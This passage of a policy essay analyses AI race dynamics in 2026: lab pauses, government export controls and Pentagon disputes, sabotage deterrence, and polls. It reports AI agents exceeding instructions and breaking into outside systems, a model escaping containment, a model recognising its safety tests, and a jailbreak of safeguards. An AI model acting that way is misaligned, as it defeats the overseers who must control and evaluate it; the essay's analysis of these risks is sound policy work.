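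Taken literally, the 2013 model fits recent events badly. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at the top of Epoch AI's index in October 2026, so Δ was close to zero, and the model predicts that neither would take any precautions. Yet both slowed down during the year, to their own disadvantage. One reason may be that no release in 2026 decided the race, and a company that lost six weeks could hope to catch up with its next release. The 2013 model describes a later stage, in which a project believes that the next system will decide the race. Restraint in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence of how companies would behave in Alder's position.

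### The pauses of 2026

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Within five months, OpenAI had paused twice and Anthropic had announced a delay.

| Announcement | What stopped | Reason | Known cost |
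|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Two weeks of some training; the largest planned run stayed on hold | An incident, and signs that a new model might be critically dangerous at hacking | Delayed research and engineering projects |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Further incidents, and safeguards that needed repair | "A real competitive cost", with no figure |
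| Anthropic, 30 November | The first stage of training its next frontier model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks, and the work of over 100 more staff |

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents went beyond their instructions and got into outside computer systems.

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this stage, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The company had separately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume as it met stricter security rules, with priority for safety and alignment work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during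 a security sprint after the July incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that the company gave no date for restarting its largest run.

The September pause was broader. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI planned to resume training after checking its repairs and attacking its own defences again. It abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned to start a new one with better alignment. A few days later it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described this delay as the latest step in an effort to slow down.

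A pause gives a company time to look for problems, but the company may still not learn whether its model is safe. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) praises OpenAI for its expensive decision to pause, but notes that its model Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. The pause had reduced some of the danger inside the company, but it had not established whether the model was aligned.

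Without citing an incident, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, when a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data, from November to January. It said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

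UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will recover some of the lost time. Outsiders cannot check how much will be recovered. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

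### How much time the delay bought

Using its model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

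Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research could matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the transition to automated AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little during the wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

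These estimates measure time but not how Anthropic uses it. If its new clusters prevent someone from stealing the weights, the delay could preserve a lead of several months. Alder could also delay to improve security, but six weeks of that work would use up more than a third of its four-month lead. Theft would erase the whole lead, so judged by the lead alone, a delay that ruled out theft would be worthwhile only if theft were otherwise more than about 35 per cent likely. The delay would be easier to justify if the six weeks also made Alder's own system safer.

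### What Google and Meta did meanwhile

Google was trying to catch up. It had not released a flagship model since Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it never released the Gemini 3.5 Pro it had promised for June. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August, said in late September that Google wanted to release an early version of Gemini 4 "as soon as possible" and would "continue the fast-paced iterations", according to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

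Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory from day to day by then, and his support did not stop Google's releases. Google had gone almost a year without a new flagship model, so it would probably have hurried even if nobody else had paused. The releases therefore show that other companies' pauses did not make Google stop, but they are weak evidence about whether the pauses made it go faster.

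On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said that every developer already had reason to train its models safely at its own pace, because customers want AI they can trust and a company whose model causes harm faces significant liability. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent earlier in the year for security work (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He also said that Meta used most of its computing power for products, not for AI that improves itself.

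Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, such as stolen data or a broken hospital network. But a company worth $1 trillion that causes $20 trillion of damage can pay for at most a twentieth of it, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue. Customers also notice when an AI agent deletes their files, but they cannot see whether it would stay honest in untested situations.

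By October, Meta's Muse models had reached the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, concluded that this ended any hope of pacing AI, because in game theory coordination fails if one party does not comply. This is too general, since a company can still make its own system safer while a rival refuses to slow down. But it does hold for a danger that any one developer could cause, because Meta would then set the timetable for everyone.

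A leader that slows down may also slow its followers, because they learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held back their new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might widen. One company acting alone would slow its followers much less, since Birch could follow OpenAI or Google instead of Alder.

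### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's published rules on the safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. These rules are supposed to hold even when competition makes them inconvenient, but some frameworks include an exception for that situation.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

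A company can remain safer than a careless rival while its own safety standards fall a long way. If a rival's system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI's has a 5 per cent chance, the total risk is about 34 per cent. OpenAI could let its own risk rise to 25 per cent and still be the safer of the two, but the total would then be about 48 per cent. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, provided that OpenAI does not use the marginal-risk argument to blame the rival for the whole increase. If other companies adopted the same clause, each could relax its safeguards a little in response to the last company that did so, which is the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

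Rodriguez reads the clause as an admission that OpenAI may have to cut corners if someone else does. But OpenAI made its safety requirements stricter in 2026. In September, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any major reinforcement-learning run it expects to make a model much more capable, whereas older frameworks focused on finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the stricter requirements slow its releases. The company said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so it has an opportunity to remove the clause.

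Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that stopping alone while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe.

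The new condition is hard to apply in a close race. When two companies are tied, each can say that it isn't leading, and neither has to stop. Even Alder, with a four-month lead, might persuade itself that Birch was keeping something better private. The old promise was easier to enforce because it depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards. But if a company expected to break that promise under pressure, changing it in advance may have been more honest.

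Anthropic's November delay did not depend on what its rivals did. Tech Trenches had criticised an earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival joined in, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it. It acknowledges that the new one has no such condition, but objects that Anthropic can still end the pause whenever it chooses.

### Whether a careful company makes the race safer

Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the main argument for a careful company competing at the frontier. He expects rivals to copy such a company's practices to compete for customers, staff and public approval, and thinks this works to some extent even if the company is not in the lead. He says "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

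Embedded evaluators are a good example. OpenAI has done less than it promised, but it would probably not have promised to admit them in September if Anthropic had not done so first.

Events that month also support the critics. Ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which gave its rivals a reason to hurry. OpenAI halved the prices of its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models on the same day, according to Clubic's *Gemini 4* (2026).

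In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety practices, and so draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example from second place, which gives it less reason to push for first. Mowshowitz also slightly doubts Amodei's story about new recruits, because people who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whichever practice they think it values, and so mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

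The race model gives a rough idea of what the example would have to achieve. With public capabilities and the figures in the table, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42 per cent to 53 per cent. To bring it back to 42 per cent, the newcomer would have to reduce everyone's enmity from 0.5 to about 0.35. The model treats all teams alike, so it leaves out the possibility that the newcomer is more careful or invents safety methods that need fewer resources, and Anthropic would reasonably claim both. But the newcomer adds to the competition as soon as it enters, while its good influence depends on what the others choose to copy.

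Alder is already near the front, so it can't avoid that downside by staying out of the race. It can still choose which of its advances to make public. Publishing a test or a shutdown procedure sets an example without showing Birch how to build a stronger system, while launching a more capable product mostly pressures Birch to launch one too.

### What investors can do to a careful project

Anthropic told investors about its delay before it told the public. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches found this in the risk factors, the section that warns buyers what might go wrong. The same section warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

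Investors bought the shares anyway, and the $81 billion offering in November was the largest on record. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the shares rose by 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45, as WPXI reported. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the prospectus had already disclosed it and the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. It does suggest that concern about a delay of this size did not outweigh the other reasons to buy.

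A longer delay might be expensive, and lost sales would be the smaller part of the cost. Suppose Alder is worth $1 trillion and sells $2 billion of AI services a week. If it loses a tenth of its sales during a six-week delay, it gives up $1.2 billion. But if investors think the delay makes Alder two percentage points more likely to fall behind for good, and that falling behind would halve its value, its market value would fall by $10 billion.

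Investors have little reason to weigh the avoided catastrophe against that loss. A global catastrophe would wipe out their other investments too, so preventing one does not make Alder's shares a better buy than any other company's. Smaller accidents do lower its share price, because they drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Investors may therefore reward Alder for better network security but treat months of checking for hidden misalignment as a pure expense.

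Anthropic's founders can outvote its public shareholders, so investors cannot order it to speed up. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for chips and harder to keep employees who own shares. As Rodriguez points out, a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers at the same time. A project with plenty of cash can survive these losses for a few months, which is all that Alder needs. But a project that must raise money before its next training run has to satisfy investors while it decides whether to deploy.

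Alder would do better to raise the money early and warn investors, as Anthropic did, that it may delay or shelve its best system. Investors who dislike that risk can stay away or pay less. If Alder doesn't tell them until the system is finished, it will have to explain the delay to people who bought shares expecting a launch.

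## Pressure from governments

A government can order Alder to hold its system back or try to make Alder hand it over. American officials used or threatened several such measures in 2026. They had no law written for frontier AI, so they relied on laws about exports, military purchasing and industrial mobilisation.

| What officials want | Instrument in American law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To forbid a release | Export controls, which can bar foreigners from a technology | Using a model over the internet may not count as an export |
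| To see the system early | A voluntary agreement, or a demand for information under the Defense Production Act | A company can decline the first, and the second yields only information |
| To set terms of use | Government contracts | The company can refuse to sign |
| To punish a refusal | Designation as a supply-chain risk | It covers government work, and courts can review it |
| To take control | Defense Production Act orders, or a new law | The Act's power to seize property lapsed in 1953 |

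The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used another part of the Act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials might try to use the Act to demand a version of Alder's system without some safeguard, but no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to make a product it does not sell. The Supreme Court limited outright seizure in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress.

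### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms of use for Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down because he was concerned that the military might use it for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category intended mainly for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage.

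Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

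On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

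Both rulings were in force after that decision. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the appeals court's ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any project with a good alignment technique, because a military customer has more reason to fear a system's refusals when the developer can reliably decide what it will refuse. If Alder trains its system never to help anyone seize power illegally, the Pentagon could treat that limit as a defect in a weapon.

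Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon, keep its restrictions and still complete its record share offering in November. The Pentagon was also able to do without Anthropic, since OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Alder would find it harder to refuse, and the government would find it harder to replace Alder. No other supplier would have an equally capable system while Alder's lead lasted, so the government would have a much stronger reason to compel Alder than to replace it.

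### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which covers early access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners receive it, and can help choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and one clause states that the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

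Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both were the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic cut off everyone, explaining in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could not check users' nationality quickly enough.

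Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify security flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said this could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

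Those were Anthropic's own tests, but the government's later actions are fairly consistent with the results. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The department restored access to Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable became publicly available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

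Anthropic had to make concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, a share of its computing power for testing, and prompt warning of serious ways around its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

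The legal basis was uncertain. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called it plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Commerce can immediately require a company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote use by foreigners under export law, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it.

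Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical of the legal basis for the controls. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners of every nationality. Commerce might argue that access counts as an export because users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But export law does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backward from the program to its source code. A customer sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

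### OpenAI's limited release

During the same weeks, as OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

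The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including defenders of computer networks. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after receiving what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a green light from the administration. Altman described the talks to CNBC as a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune (2026).

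### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, of the think tank Center for American Progress, argued in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that these events created a "de facto" licensing system without a licensing law. Writing on the legal website Lawfare in October, he pointed out that the administration had still not published its voluntary framework. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

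Conner had set out the argument at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence. But after Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, any other company had to consider what might happen if it refused a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request and then waited for permission. Conner also fears that a president could secretly favour one company by approving its model and holding back a competitor's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion about licensing on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began.

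Two cases are weak evidence of a system, and a company could refuse and go to court. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop it from doing so. But Conner's description fits Alder's situation well, because Alder has so little time. The appeals court ruled about six months after the Pentagon made its designation, and Alder's whole lead is four months. A judge might stop an unlawful order sooner, but even a 13-day wait like OpenAI's would take up nearly all of the half-month Alder has for using its system.

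The government could avoid that loss by testing the system during the month Alder spends checking it. Its staff would have to start early and already know how to assess such a system, much like the embedded evaluators. They would also need to test for more than hacking, the only ability the June order requires them to measure. Two days before the Commerce letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing that also covered biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, with safeguards against political favouritism.

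The interventions also did some harm to security. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, concluded that the withdrawal hurt network defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, warned that limits on American releases could help Chinese companies win foreign markets. A few weeks' delay probably made little difference to the technical race. But foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without warning, which gives them a lasting reason to prefer models whose weights they can download.

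### A project run by the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would not leave superintelligence to private companies. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies could work for the government without being owned by it, much as aerospace companies work for the Pentagon. By December 2026, the government had forced a model off the market but had not taken over any leading developer.

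His case for such a project rests largely on security and time. He argued that no company can by itself protect its weights from a determined foreign state, and that a combined national effort could gain a long enough lead to spend some months of it on safety. He also thought that a superintelligence would be a military power and should be under a public chain of command rather than a chief executive.

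A merger's effect on the time available for using the system depends on how long the merger takes. Suppose the government combines Alder with Birch, and the nearest outside project is six months behind. Better security cuts the loss from leaks to half a month, and applying and checking the technique still takes two and a half months. That leaves three months for using the system, compared with half a month for Alder alone. But the staff need security clearances, the computers may have to move to a guarded site, and the two groups of engineers have to learn each other's methods. If all this delays the safety work by two and a half months, the merged project has no more time than Alder had, and a longer delay leaves it with less.

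Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively concluded that centralising Western AGI development was a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. One project would end the race among Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China. They were unsure of the overall effect on security, because a single project could be easier to guard but also more tempting to attack.

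*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses the argument for a national race to argue against one. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, other states have a reason to attack before anyone builds it. A government that wins the race may also lose control of the system or use it against its own citizens. The argument applies most strongly to a secret crash programme and less to a state that only provides guards, computing power and inspectors.

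This kind of help, as in Greenblatt's Plan B, would give Alder much of what Aschenbrenner wanted without centralizing every decision. But officials who pay for Alder's security can later ask for control as well.

### The technique after a takeover

Alder's technique would still work if a government took over the project, because anyone with the weights, the training code and the staff can keep using it. But officials who already control an army would then decide what the system is for.

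Limits on use would be much easier to remove. Training can remove a refusal as well as create one, so the new managers could order the AI retrained to obey commands it had refused. Alder's safety case would no longer apply, because Alder examined the system before this retraining, and a new check would take about another month. Under pressure from a foreign rival, officials might skip the check, arguing that the technique had worked once.

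A takeover could also remove the people who understand the technique. The June order denied foreign employees access to Anthropic's two newest models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. If a quarter of Alder's alignment team were foreign and lost access on the first day, the rest would have to learn their colleagues' parts of the work while finishing it.

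Government secrecy would make it harder to share the technique. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government classify sensitive nuclear research, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI. The First Amendment would make it hard to stop private researchers from publishing, but government staff with security clearances have much less freedom to publish. Classification might keep Alder's method from a reckless state, but also from Birch if Birch remained independent.

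A government can provide some protections that a company lacks, including inspectors with legal powers, courts and committees of elected politicians. These would help only if they had access to the secret work and could act within weeks. Alder could improve its position by agreeing terms with the government before any crisis. It could ask for early security clearances for its foreign researchers and a rule that nobody may remove a safeguard without a new safety case and the consent of an independent body. A later government could break such an agreement, but it could not hide this from the people who had signed it.

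### Sabotage between states

Other governments may not wait to see who ends up controlling Alder's system. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to dominate AI. The rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of its system.

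Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threatened states to respond with sabotage. A state might begin with spying, then secretly damage a training run, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. In their view, the threat of sabotage would deter any state from making an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation fairly well. To make it more stable, they suggest that states agree on the steps of escalation, make their projects more transparent, and build data centres far from cities.

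Hendrycks and his co-authors also oppose a national crash programme, because a huge guarded site would show China what the United States was trying to do and where to strike. Aschenbrenner wanted a national project to protect the lead needed for safety work. If they are right, such a project could provoke an attack that would destroy it.

MAIM could help by deterring everyone from rushing, including careless states. But careful projects face the same threat of attack. A hostile state may fear Alder more once it knows Alder's alignment technique works, since an aligned system will reliably serve Alder's government. If the state destroys Alder's data centre, Birch becomes the leader without an alignment technique. A partly successful attack could be even worse, for example if it disabled the monitors but left the system running.

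Deterrence also requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Satellites can detect large buildings, but a rival may be able to improve its algorithms without constructing any. To see more, states will have to spy more, and the target may mistake the spying for preparations to attack.

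Even good detection would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a state has a 2 per cent chance of making such a bid in a given year. Its rival's spies would detect a real bid 80 per cent of the time and would wrongly report one in 5 per cent of other years. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is:

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

The rival may attack anyway. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a real bid, and the expected loss from attacking is a tenth of the loss from letting the bid succeed, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the bid is real is above 20 per cent. A state that followed this rule would attack after every alarm, even though about three out of four alarms would be false.

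Both sides also need to know what would trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of MIRI, called for clearer thresholds. Nuclear states can recognise a missile launch, but no comparable event marks the point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. If the threshold is low, states will threaten each other over normal commercial training runs. If it is high, one side may cross it before the other has time to notice, decide and act.

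*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025) raises the danger that an attack could start a war. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to refrain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to threaten a first strike against property on a nuclear power's territory. Secret sabotage is a more believable threat because it is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it also deters less, since a project that cannot tell an attack from an ordinary fault will repair the damage and continue.

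### Trump's and China's answers to a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei asked frontier developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Trump rejected the idea within hours. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "very negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. But he said the government could add some guardrails, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026).

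The next day he posted that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. His claim about government power fits what his officials had done in June. He objected to anything that might make the United States lose its lead, but not to controlling particular companies or their releases, and his White House later made an agreement with developers on independent evaluations. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious incident, since Congress was divided too.

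China's Foreign Ministry objected to a different part of the proposal, Amodei's call to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI technology. The ministry rejected attempts to hold back the country's development, and the state-backed newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of a Cold War mentality. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi Jinping called for more cooperation, more open-source AI and a global pact on governing the technology, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*.

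These statements do not show that China would refuse to slow down on equal terms. Amodei's plan would have left the United States ahead, and few governments would accept a pause that makes their disadvantage permanent. Xi's enthusiasm for open-source AI is a separate problem, because nobody can recall published weights. Each government could cite the other as a reason to continue. Trump pointed to China when he refused to slow American companies, and American chip restrictions give China a reason to distrust any slowdown Americans propose.

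### Faster development, slower release

In 2026, the American government delayed the sale of new models but encouraged companies to develop them quickly. The June order gives officials time with a finished model before outside partners receive it, and the limits on GPT-5.6 applied to customers. Neither stopped a company from using its new model to build the next one. The export order did apply inside Anthropic, but only to its foreign employees. Such measures can keep a dangerous hacking tool from criminals, but they also lengthen the period of internal use, which outsiders can hardly examine.

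Fear of a government takeover may also push a project to deploy sooner. In the earlier example, Alder's own risk was 10 per cent and falling by a percentage point a month, while the risk from rivals was 0.5 per cent a month, so Alder did better to wait. If its leaders thought a takeover would be as bad as a global catastrophe, they would deploy at once when the monthly chance of a takeover was above about 0.6 per cent. If they thought it a tenth as bad, the threshold would be about 6 per cent. A government that wants Alder to wait should therefore say early what it will and will not do with the system.

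A foreign threat of sabotage could lead a project to slow down or to hurry. It encourages delay while the project is still far from a decisive advantage, because its rivals have time to carry out the threat. Close to that point, the project may decide that finishing quickly and in secret is safer than remaining a target for another month. Alder would be under the most pressure to hurry during the few weeks it had set aside for checking its technique.

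## Public opposition and public consent

Even with its government's approval, Alder could lose the public's. People can sue over the harm its system does, refuse to buy it, keep data centres out of their towns, or vote for politicians who would ban it. Alder's staff can refuse to work on it.

### What Americans say about AI

In October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Polls earlier in the year had found much the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February chose "too quickly", 2 per cent "too slowly" and 19 per cent "about the right pace", while 16 per cent were not sure. In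 a YouGov (2026) poll for the *Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents said too quickly, so neither party can easily dismiss the complaint as the other's.

In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). But someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent could reasonably choose "somewhat concerned". Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that the article compares.

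Fear of extinction from AI did not decide many votes last summer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and did name it. By September AI had become a central issue in the midterm elections, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed this to electricity bills and jobs.

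These questions were about AI in general, not about whether people would accept a system that outside experts had found to be safe, or would want Alder to use one against a more dangerous system. The nearest evidence is in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026), in which 81 per cent wanted a person as well as AI to read medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate. Reading a scan is very different from ending the acute risk period, but the answer suggests that a good safety case would not win people over by itself, and that many would also want to know who could overrule the system.

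### How opposition could reach a deployment

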